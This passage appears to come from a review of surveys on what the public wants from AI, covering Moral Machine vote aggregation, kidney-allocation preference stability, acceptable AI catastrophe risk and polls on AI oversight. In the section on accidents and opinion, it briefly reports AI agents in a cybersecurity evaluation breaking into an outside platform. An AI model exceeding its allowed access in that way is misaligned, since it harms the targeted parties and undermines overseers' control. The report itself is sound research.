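where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference of 0 into a chance of 50 percent and a difference of 1 into about 84 percent. The software looks for the weights that best account for the voter's choices.

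The next step averages all the voters' weights into one summary model. In a crash, the car would use this model to predict how society would rank the available outcomes, then apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only if the car had no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. One may count only first choices, while another gives points for every position. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with their kind of model, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. The car therefore only has to calculate the scores. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated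 Systems* (2022) extends the approach to other ways of defining the best outcome, including one based on what a majority prefers. It also warns that such a system must not reward people for lying about their preferences or voting several times, which is a practical concern for a public website.

Averaging voters' weights can still overrule a majority. Suppose a car must kill either two adults or one child. Two voters each give a weight of −0.5 to every death and a further −0.3 if the victim is a child. They score the adults' deaths at −1.0 and the child's at −0.8, so they would let the child die. A third voter uses weights of −0.2 and −0.9, scores the deaths at −0.4 and −1.1, and would let the adults die. The average weights are −0.4 and −0.5, so the summary model scores the adults' deaths at −0.8 and the child's at −0.9. The car therefore kills the adults, although two of the three voters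 would have let the child die.

Some people may accept this result because the third voter felt more strongly, but the weights also depend on how consistently people answer. The model assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so it tends to give larger weights to people who are more consistent. Someone who follows a simple rule without hesitation can therefore have more influence than someone who finds each case difficult.

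### The option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine does not let visitors say directly that age or gender should make no difference. To test whether this affects the results, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Of those who had to choose which group the car should save, 96 percent chose children over elderly people and 88 percent chose women over men. When others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 77 percent did so for age and 98 percent for gender.

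In a published reply, the makers of the Moral Machine pointed out that the two original options mentioned killing and the new third option did not. They said the third option could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second survey of 843 Americans, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Support for equal treatment by age fell to 61 percent, so the wording probably explains part of the original result, but most people still chose equal treatment. The table compares this second survey with the Moral Machine.

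| Attribute | Effect in the Moral Machine | Chose to ignore the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.51 | 18% |
| Age | 0.49 | 61% |
| Social status | 0.35 | 85% |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 89% |
| Gender | 0.12 | 93% |

Both methods rank the five attributes in the same order of importance, but they suggest different policies. The Moral Machine implies that the public wants cars to favour the young, and the survey that most people want cars to ignore age. As with the framing experiments, the ranking seems more reliable than any single answer.

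Social status had the same effect in the Moral Machine as crossing legally, but in the second survey 53 percent of people wanted cars to favour law-abiding pedestrians, while 85 percent wanted cars to ignore status. The Moral Machine's makers found a similar gap in answers from 585,531 of their own users, who could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter. Users still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and the lawful, but now wanted people of different status treated equally. The makers suggest that the original choices revealed a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

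Paulo and colleagues note that each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier choices, and people may have left it nearby to seem consistent. That would make the sliders agree with the original results more than they should, so the continued preference for the young is weak evidence. The change for social status is more convincing because users had to move the sliders away from their starting positions.

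Paulo and colleagues also observe that equal treatment can mean either ignoring people's characteristics or choosing at random whom to save. The difference matters when the groups differ in size, because a coin toss would kill the larger group half the time. Hardly anyone in these surveys wanted to save fewer people. Researchers would need to specify in future surveys which meaning they intend.

### A single crash and a general rule

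In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objects that the Moral Machine presents one crash at a time, although a car's software will apply the same rule to every crash. In her words, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She imagines a supermarket car park full of cars that spare children at the expense of old people. Children could run around safely, but old people would risk their lives to buy groceries. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. A rule that gave less protection to people who cross illegally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

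The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car could not stop, which should be rare at parking speed. But the argument holds even if few people die. Human drivers in an emergency react too quickly to follow a considered policy, whereas cars running identical software would put the same group at a disadvantage every time. Jaques adds that thinking about policy brings up solutions the website leaves out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines.

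Researchers could instead ask people about the overall effects of a rule. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would reduce this to 15 passengers and five cyclists, and another to one passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs cut total deaths from 100 to 20, but the second saves only one cyclist. Comparing the programs shows who gains from each policy, which a single crash scenario cannot show.

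Mentioning a policy may not be enough to change people's answers. When Bigman and Gray asked how cars should be programmed, nearly all the participants who were forced to choose still favoured children. They might have answered differently if the question had described how the rule would affect older people's risk on the road.

### Public preference and the German rule

In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving published guidelines that Awad and colleagues described in 2018 as the only official ones on such dilemmas. Rule 7 puts human life before animal life, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the visitors' preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest on the website.

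The conflict depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In the surveys by Bigman and Gray, most people agreed with the commission about age when they could choose equal treatment, so the evidence does not establish that the public rejects the German rule. Awad and colleagues may still be right to expect a strong public backlash the first time a self-driving car kills a child in such a dilemma, since people can support a rule in general and be outraged by one of its results.

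The commission was less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the Moral Machine team, points out that the guidelines endorse programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but also prohibit offsetting victims against one another. A programmer would find it hard to follow both instructions when a car could save five people by hitting one. The article suggests that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts cannot agree.

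According to Paulo and colleagues, the philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), arguing that majorities can be wrong and that voting on ethics is like deciding whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. He also accuses the researchers of ignoring the law. In 1884, an English court found two shipwrecked sailors guilty of murder even though they had killed and eaten a cabin boy to survive. Harris doubts that a programmer could lawfully decide in advance to sacrifice an innocent road user.

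Paulo and colleagues reply that legislatures can change the law and may consider public preferences when they do, as long as they respect constitutional rights. They also distinguish the sailors' emergency from the regulation of crashes that are bound to recur among millions of cars. They cite evidence that the order and wording of questions sway moral philosophers' intuitions as much as other people's. This evidence weakens the case for leaving these decisions entirely to philosophers, but it does not show that the majority is right.

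Harris's objection is most persuasive when the majority would benefit at a minority's expense. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70 percent elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly. More votes would not make this rule fairer to the young, who would bear the extra risk. Rights such as equal treatment exist partly to prevent majorities from making such decisions. Paulo and colleagues also mention proposals for combining public views with ethical theory, such as collective reflective equilibrium.

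The Moral Machine's makers write in Behavioral Scientist that nobody should translate the public's answers directly into policy or give them to engineers to code into cars. They argue that policymakers should know what the public thinks so that they can either follow it or prepare to explain why they did not. Furey and Hill reply that members of the project had already helped build a voting system that turned the same data into decisions. The system keeps legal constraints but would let votes decide whatever the law left open.

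Using crowdsourced results to alert officials to public concerns is easier to justify than using them as a tiebreaker. Even an unrepresentative sample can show that many people care about sparing children, and officials can then investigate further. A tiebreaker has to reflect what the public actually prefers, which requires a representative sample and a question whose answer does not reverse when people get a third option.

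### Kidneys and repeated choices

Kidney allocation is a more practical test of crowdsourced ethics because hospitals already have to choose between patients. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient. The researchers used the answers only to choose between exchange plans that would give the largest possible number of patients a kidney, so public preferences could never reduce the number of transplants.

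For each patient type, the researchers calculated a weight. The probability that a random person prefers type i to type j is

w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If 90 percent of people prefer a young patient to an old one, the system weights the young patient nine times as heavily as the old one. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this does not make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. Those people might all prefer the young patient only slightly. The weight measures how widely people agree, but the system treats it as a measure of how much benefit a transplant brings.

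In most studies, participants also answer each question only once, so the results don't show whether they would give the same answer the next day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of fictional kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the layout changed so that participants would be less likely to notice. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people who completed at least half of the questions.

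On three easy pairs of patients, participants made their own most common choice at least 99 percent of the time, but on three controversial pairs they departed from it 12 to 14 percent of the time. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight, elderly dependants and the hours they could work afterwards. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time for all six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar results for dilemmas about whether to sacrifice some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their answers when researchers asked again.

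Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they switched more often when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients about equally, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. Some may have been indifferent, in which case choosing a different patient on another day does not show a change in values. Others may have been working out a preference as they answered, as in Slovic's account of constructed preferences.

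Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 73 percent. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each session had only sixty answers, too few to build a precise model. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule with no inconsistency, models from different sessions agreed only 89 percent of the time, so roughly half of people's apparent disagreement with themselves may come from the modelling. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise and probably raised their agreement.

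Changes of mind matter less for an average than for a model of one person. In one controversial pair, 53 percent of all answers favoured the first patient. Boerstler and colleagues say that people switched their answers often enough to make it hard to be certain that this was the dominant choice. But if people switched at random about 14 percent of the time, the underlying figure would be about 54 percent, because random switching pulls the result toward 50 percent without reversing it. The small sample is a bigger reason to doubt that the first patient was the dominant choice.

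The average is less useful for a system that serves one person. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also collected kidney choices over two weeks, found that models of individuals predicted choices better than models of groups. An AI agent might therefore do better to learn its own user's priorities, but if it learned them in one session, it could mistake a temporary answer to a difficult dilemma for a settled view. Data from the Moral Machine cannot show how often people change such answers, because its visitors almost never see the same dilemma twice.

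### Certain harm and possible harm

Visitors to the Moral Machine know exactly who will die if the car swerves and who will die if it does not. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is unrealistic but say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. The simplification removes the main question about AI agents, which is how much chance of harm to accept.

In Buchak's formula, the risk function r matters only when an action's outcome is uncertain. A very cautious person and a risk-neutral person who agree about the value of each life will therefore give the same answer to every dilemma with certain outcomes, so forty million decisions of this kind contain no information about anyone's risk attitude.

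A small change would reintroduce risk. Suppose that swerving will certainly kill one pedestrian, while staying on course has a 15 percent chance of killing five and otherwise harms nobody. Staying on course causes 0.75 deaths on average, so a risk-neutral person who counts only deaths prefers it. With the cautious function r(p) = p², staying on course is worth −5 + 0.7225 × 5, or about −1.4, which is worse than the certain loss of one life. Researchers could vary the 15 percent to find the point at which each person changes their answer. The example of passengers and cyclists does not test risk attitudes, because both programs cause the same total number of deaths.

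The existing studies are more useful for deciding how an agent should treat different people. Users might want everyone else's agents to check an accusation before sending it, but prefer that their own agent send their complaints at once. That would be a social dilemma like the one with cars, and a survey could test for it by asking people which agent they would want others to use and which they would choose for themselves. The survey should also include the option of asking the user first, because an agent about to send an email usually has time to ask, unlike a car with failed brakes.

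## Surveys that ask how much risk from AI is acceptable

Some surveys ask how much risk of harm from AI people would accept. The main example is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94 percent of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending human life by 20 years.

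The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) leads with the aviation result, but that result is hard to turn into a risk limit. Aviation's "safety standards" could mean its death rate, or its inspections, licences and crash investigations. Someone who has inspections in mind is asking for a kind of oversight, not a particular failure rate. Noetel's account of the question also mentions no trade-off, and few people will say they want AI to be less safe than planes if they can have the extra safety without giving anything up. The 94 percent figure is therefore good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but weak evidence of how safe they want it to be. Other polls also find Australians wary of AI. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a survey by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, in which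 65 percent said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52 percent in 2024.

### Comparing AI with flying

Noetel, a psychologist at the university, compares what Australians expect with what forecasters predict. He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates. Flying has a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. Four thousand times that toll is 600,000 deaths a year, or roughly five full Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

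He does not show the calculation, but published forecasts come close to reproducing both multiples. They come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were a chance of about 2 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 0.38 percent for human extinction caused by AI. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the average number of deaths is

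0.0038 × 8 billion + (0.02 − 0.0038) × 0.8 billion ≈ 43 million

Over 75 years, that is about 580,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times aviation's annual toll. The experts' forecasts of 12 percent and 3 percent imply 312 million deaths over the same period, which is about 4.2 million a year, or 28,000 times aviation's toll.

About 70 percent of the 43 million deaths come from the 0.38 percent chance of extinction. If that chance were half as large, the multiple would fall from 3,900 to about 2,600. Anyone can check aviation's 150 deaths against accident records, while the AI figure is an average of opinions from people who have never seen an AI catastrophe and whose estimates differ about sevenfold. But even if the superforecasters were overestimating both chances a hundredfold, AI would still be about 40 times as deadly as flying.

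The average also doesn't show how differently the deaths would occur. Planes kill some people in most years, whereas the forecasts imply a 98 percent chance of no AI catastrophe and a 2 percent chance that at least 800 million people die. A person who dreads disasters that kill many people at once may consider this much worse than 580,000 separate deaths a year. She also cannot avoid the AI risk. Averaged over the world's population, it is about 1 in 14,000 per person per year, the same as the risk from taking six flights a day.

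Noetel's comparison concerns every way AI might cause mass death, including by helping people build biological weapons. It has little bearing on an agent that buys the wrong ticket once in 1,000 tasks, because nobody dies. Before applying aviation's standard to such an agent, a regulator would have to decide which errors are equivalent to a crash. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), aviation rules define the failures they limit as those that prevent safe flight and landing, and allow at most one per billion flight hours.

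### Whether the answers fit together

Only half of the Australians refused a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, that risk means an average of eight million deaths, or about 700 times aviation's toll over 75 years. If everyone who did not refuse the risk would accept it, at least 44 percent of respondents wanted aviation's level of safety but also accepted a risk hundreds of times higher.

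Respondents may have had good reasons for these answers. The aviation question offered nothing in return for more risk, while the other question offered an end to climate change and 20 more years of life. People often accept more risk for a larger benefit, as Starr argued in 1969. Those who supported the delay could also want aviation's level of safety. They preferred a 0.5 percent risk to a 5 percent risk, but they did not say that 0.5 percent, which is about 350 times aviation's toll, was low enough. One person could therefore reasonably give all three answers, but a regulator cannot combine them into a single limit.

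The refusals are harder to explain than the acceptances. Take someone who expects to live another 40 years and thinks only of herself. The bargain gives her a 99 percent chance of gaining 20 years and a 1 percent chance of losing 40. If she is risk-neutral, she should accept any risk below one in three. If she is risk-avoidant in Buchak's sense, with r(p) = pᵏ, the bargain is worth

−40 + 0.99ᵏ × 60

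With the cautious r(p) = p² from earlier examples, this is about 19 years, so she should still accept. She should refuse only if the exponent k is above 40, which means judging the bargain by the worst of more than 40 independent tries, and few people are that cautious.

People who refused were probably thinking about more than their own lifespans. Some may have been concerned for their children or future generations. Others may have believed that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity, or doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. Better evidence about the benefits might persuade the doubters but would not affect people who reject the gamble on principle. A follow-up question asking why people refused would distinguish these two groups.

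The delay question also involves a trade-off between lives. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, cutting its risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent prevents 36 million deaths on average. A ten-year delay that achieves this cut saves lives on average unless advanced AI would have saved more than 3.6 million people a year, or about 6 percent of all deaths worldwide. For a 50-year delay that achieves the same cut, the threshold is 720,000 a year. Someone who expects AI to cure common cancers could reasonably oppose both delays. Respondents who had not thought about the cures that a delay would postpone may have seen little harm in waiting, and putting the risk at 5 percent in the question also implies that the danger is serious. Support might be lower if the question began with a risk of 0.05 percent.

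### How researchers measure risk attitudes

Economists and psychologists use better-tested methods of *elicitation*, meaning procedures for getting people to state or show their preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues review those a developer might use to fit an AI agent to its user.

The simplest method is self-report. An AI travel assistant could ask how early its user usually gets to the airport and how often she misses a flight. Her answers may be misleading, because people remember unusual trips better than ordinary ones and like to present themselves well. General questions work better. The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable measure of their overall attitude. Self-reports also predicted how much risk people took in experiments with real money. But the survey by O'Shaughnessy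 and colleagues suggests that a general attitude may not carry over to AI.

A *multiple price list*, such as Holt and Laury's ten choices between lotteries, makes a risky option gradually more attractive until the participant switches to it. Clatterbuck and colleagues adapt the method to travel. One itinerary has a 40 percent chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16. The other has a 40 percent chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a risk-neutral traveller has no preference between them. If a user switches to the second itinerary only when its chance of taking 8 hours rises to 60 percent, which lowers its average to 12.8 hours, she accepts the added uncertainty only if it saves her 2.4 hours on average.

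Price lists can be tiring, and the order and range of the rows may influence where people switch. Researchers can instead show random pairs of lotteries, one pair at a time. Each choice is easier, but researchers have to combine many answers in a statistical model to estimate a person's risk attitude. They can also ask a single question with several possible answers. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and decide how much of it to put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything.

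SARA's question about a 1 percent risk is like one row of a price list. If a respondent refuses that risk, her limit for that particular benefit is below 1 percent, but her answer doesn't show whether she would accept 0.9 percent or only one in a billion. Questions about more risk levels could have found the point where each person switches from accepting to refusing.

Different methods of measuring risk attitudes often give different results for the same person. In *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), Andreas Pedroni, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people six behavioural tests of risk attitude, most of them built on lotteries or simple games. The results were inconsistent across the tests, even on which people took more risk than others. The researchers suggest that people may construct a risk preference during the test, much as Slovic had argued. A related study by Frey and colleagues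 found that self-reports agreed with one another better than the behavioural tests did and were more stable over six months. This is encouraging for surveys, though part of the stability may come from people's settled image of themselves as bold or careful.

Hypothetical choices are also a poor guide to real ones. In Holt and Laury's lotteries, people took fewer risks with real money than with imaginary money, and larger stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. If AI is similar, some of the Australians who would accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in a survey would refuse a real bargain. But refusing is also easier in a survey, because respondents don't actually give up 20 years of life. Surveys could therefore overstate or understate the risk people would accept, and nobody can check by offering the real bargain.

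### Accuracy at work and in private life

Even a well-measured risk attitude does not set a single limit for every task. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of 300 adults in four English-speaking countries. Respondents were asked to rate how important it was that AI tools give accurate results, separately for work and private life. Among the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1 percent chose "extremely important" for work and 8.8 percent for private life. Including "very important" raised the shares to 67.0 and 32.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave the top answer only for work, and three only for private life.

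The questions did not mention an error rate or define accuracy. A lawyer might call accuracy extremely important and still tolerate one error in 20 in a draft she will check line by line. Someone else might call it moderately important for a navigation app and delete the app after two wrong turns. The survey is therefore good evidence that people are stricter about work, but it does not show how many errors they would accept in either setting.

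People can also depend heavily on a tool without demanding much accuracy from it. In the same survey, 34.1 percent said that losing their AI apps would significantly affect their private lives, while only 15.3 percent said so about AI tools at work. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the private-life question gave navigation apps as an example and the work question gave no examples. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that errors in private life are often minor and easy to reverse. That would not be true of an agent that transfers a family's savings, so a limit based on how hard a mistake is to undo would probably fit people's concerns better than one based on whether the user is at work.

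### Turning many answers into one limit

If everyone gave a precise and considered answer, somebody would still have to combine the answers. Suppose that five people state the highest failure rate they would accept from an agent that pays bills. Their answers are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The median is 1 in 10,000. The mean is

(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.000001) / 5 ≈ 0.0022

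or about 1 in 450. The most lenient person accounts for 90 percent of it. If she changed her answer to 1 in 10, the mean would rise to about 1 in 49 and the median would stay the same.

The mean also depends on how the researchers express the rate. If they asked how many tasks the agent should complete for each failure, the same five people would answer 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, for a mean of 222,220. The strictest person would then have the most influence, and the same five opinions would produce a limit nearly 500 times stricter.

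| Way of combining the answers | Limit | People who find it strict enough |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1 in 450 | 1 of 5 |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean number of tasks per failure | 1 in 222,220 | 4 of 5 |
| Strictest answer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 of 5 |

A majority would not vote to replace the median, as long as everyone prefers limits closer to their own. But the median exposes two of the five people to more risk than they accept. If the agent affects only its user, nobody needs to combine the answers, because each person can choose a setting. If the agent can also harm other people, the two stricter people cannot protect themselves by not using it. Buchak's rule for deciding on behalf of others would then favour the strictest answer, provided that it is reasonable to demand a limit of one failure in a million.

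Real answers about AI can be just as uneven. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 US adults in June 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a population mean of 26 percent, a median of 15 percent and a most common answer of about 1 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. These questions were about how likely a disaster is, and answers about how much risk is acceptable might be more or less spread out. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution, which would also let a regulator see how many people a proposed limit would leave dissatisfied.

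Some people will answer zero. Rethink Priorities estimated that 13 percent of US adults would put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero. The *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of the product of n answers, is 1 in 10,000 for the five tolerances above, but a single answer of zero would make it zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, excludes zeros on the grounds that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. That reasoning does not apply to tolerances, because a person who says that an agent should never send money to the wrong account may mean it, even though no developer can promise it.

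### Very small probabilities

A survey of acceptable failure rates is useful only if people can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001) by describing chemical plants whose chances of a fatal accident differed by factors of ten or more. People who read about only one plant judged it almost the same way whatever its level of risk. People distinguished the risks better when the researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers, such as car accidents.

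The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger problem when it surveyed the public alongside its tournament. The median estimate among 912 college graduates was a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample some examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. That is 0.0000067 percent, a figure few people would think to enter if asked for a percentage. The examples may also have suggested that the researchers expected tiny answers. Because the follow-up both added examples and changed the answer format, its results don't show which mattered more.

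In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the experts, most of whom had already formed considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. If so, the forecasts behind Noetel's multiple of 4,000 are more stable than the public's answers. But the employee added that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities, so even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent has little evidence to support it.

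Fixed answer options can hide small probabilities. In an older US survey of global risks, the lowest option was "less than 5% chance", which the researchers coded as 2.5 percent, as GovAI's *Appendix B* shows. If a respondent thought a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance, her answer would enter the average at 25,000 times her real estimate. A survey of acceptable risk with the same options would record the same answer for someone who accepts a 4 percent failure rate and someone who accepts one failure in a billion.

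For everyday mistakes, researchers can ask about numbers of events instead of small probabilities. Suppose that an agent makes 20 payments a month for each of 10,000 people in a town. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means that 2,400 payments a year go to the wrong account. At 1 in 10,000 the number is 240, at 1 in 100,000 it is 24, and at 1 in a million it is two or three. Respondents could see a table that lists each number with the extra minutes a month that each user would spend approving payments to achieve it, and choose the row where more checking stops being worthwhile. Half of the respondents should see the rows in reverse order, so that the researchers can tell how much the order affects the answers.

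A single catastrophe has no yearly count, so questions about it have to use probabilities. Researchers can still test whether respondents pay attention to the numbers. A future version of SARA could ask some people about a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and others about a ten-year delay that cuts it only to 4 percent. The first cut is four and a half times as large. If about 80 percent of each group supported the delay, their answers would reflect a general wish for caution, and a regulator could not use them to choose between a limit of 4 percent and one of 0.5 percent.

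## Polls and user studies about AI agents already in use

Most polls about AI ask whether development is too fast or whether the government should act, and do not mention probabilities. In autumn 2026, three national polls of this kind found that Americans were worried about AI and wanted it to develop more slowly.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on October 8. In it, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", but most people in both parties wanted AI to stay under human control.

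Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026, found that 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

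All three pollsters try to represent the whole adult population. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes weighting answers so that the sample matches census figures and the 2024 presidential vote. An earlier CBS News poll, from May 2026, interviewed 2,064 adults, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. An error of that size could not turn a majority of 64 or 86 percent into a minority.

It is hard to tell what the majorities want. The eight in ten could be asking for any of the five user roles that Feng and colleagues describe, from operator to observer, since all five include some human control.

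Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more informative because it includes a tradeoff. Eighty-six percent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. But the answers don't show how strict respondents want the standards to be, since a standard could allow one failure in 100 tasks or one in a million.

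Only one of Quinnipiac's questions singled out agents. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The question compared the two dangers but didn't measure how worried people were about either. It was also about harm to humanity, and someone who fears human misuse more may still refuse to give an agent her bank password.

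### Whether accidents change opinion

If people treat an accident as a signal of further danger, as Slovic argued, they should become more wary of AI agents after a well-publicised failure. To test this, pollsters need to ask comparable groups the same question shortly before and after such a failure.

Polls about self-driving cars come fairly close to polls about AI agents already in use. The American Automobile Association regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In early 2017, 78 percent said yes, and by late 2017 that had fallen to 63 percent. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The figure was 73 percent in April and 71 percent the following January. The crash probably raised fear, but the 10-point rise after it was smaller than the 15-point fall in the year before, so opinion about a technology few people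 had tried was already changing a lot for other reasons.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is the obvious event to study for AI agents, but although several pollsters asked about AI before or after it, their polls do not allow a usable before-and-after comparison.

Quinnipiac's polling comes closest to a before-and-after comparison because it repeated a question. In September, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from a poll it released on March 30. That is some evidence against a large and lasting shift in general opinion. But a break-in at a company that most people have never heard of could make them much warier of agents without changing what they expect from AI in daily life. Concern could also have risen sharply in July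 and fallen back by September.

Comparing results from different pollsters is harder. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace", 2 percent "too slowly" and 16 percent "not sure". AP-NORC's figure for "too quickly" in October was almost the same, at 64 percent. Among people who gave an opinion, however, the figure was 75 percent in Pew's poll and 65 percent in AP-NORC's, an apparent fall of ten points. If Pew had made the unsure respondents choose, its figure could have been anywhere from 63 to 79 percent. The two polls therefore do not suggest a large rise in concern, but they cannot show whether concern fell or stayed the same. An earlier Fox News poll, which asked registered voters about the use of AI, had results similar to AP-NORC's, with about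 60 percent saying "too quickly", 30 percent "right pace" and 6 percent "too slowly".

The Annenberg Public Policy Center could still produce a better comparison of opinion before and after the break-in. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March, and its *AI W38 Topline* covers 1,320 interviewed between June 16 and July 19. The summer survey ended too early to measure the effect of the break-in, but it could serve as the baseline if the center asks the same questions again. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a change of less than about five points between two samples could be chance. Because accidents are unpredictable, researchers who want to measure the effect of the next one would have to ask the same question about agents every month.

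### What people would hand over

Questions about particular tasks come closer to measuring whether people want an agent to act on its own or ask first. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports the sixth round of Global Dialogues, an international survey on AI. More than a thousand people took part, and about eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before acting on high-stakes matters, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics, even if it works more slowly.

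"More slowly" describes a real drawback, but vaguely. Someone who pictures one extra tap a day may prefer to be asked, then change her mind when the agent interrupts her 50 times in a morning. Very few participants had let AI handle their money, so most had to imagine the interruptions. The summary also has no details about how the project recruited them.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked about more specific tasks. It surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before and showed each of them nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.95 for physical health and 1.51 for mental health.

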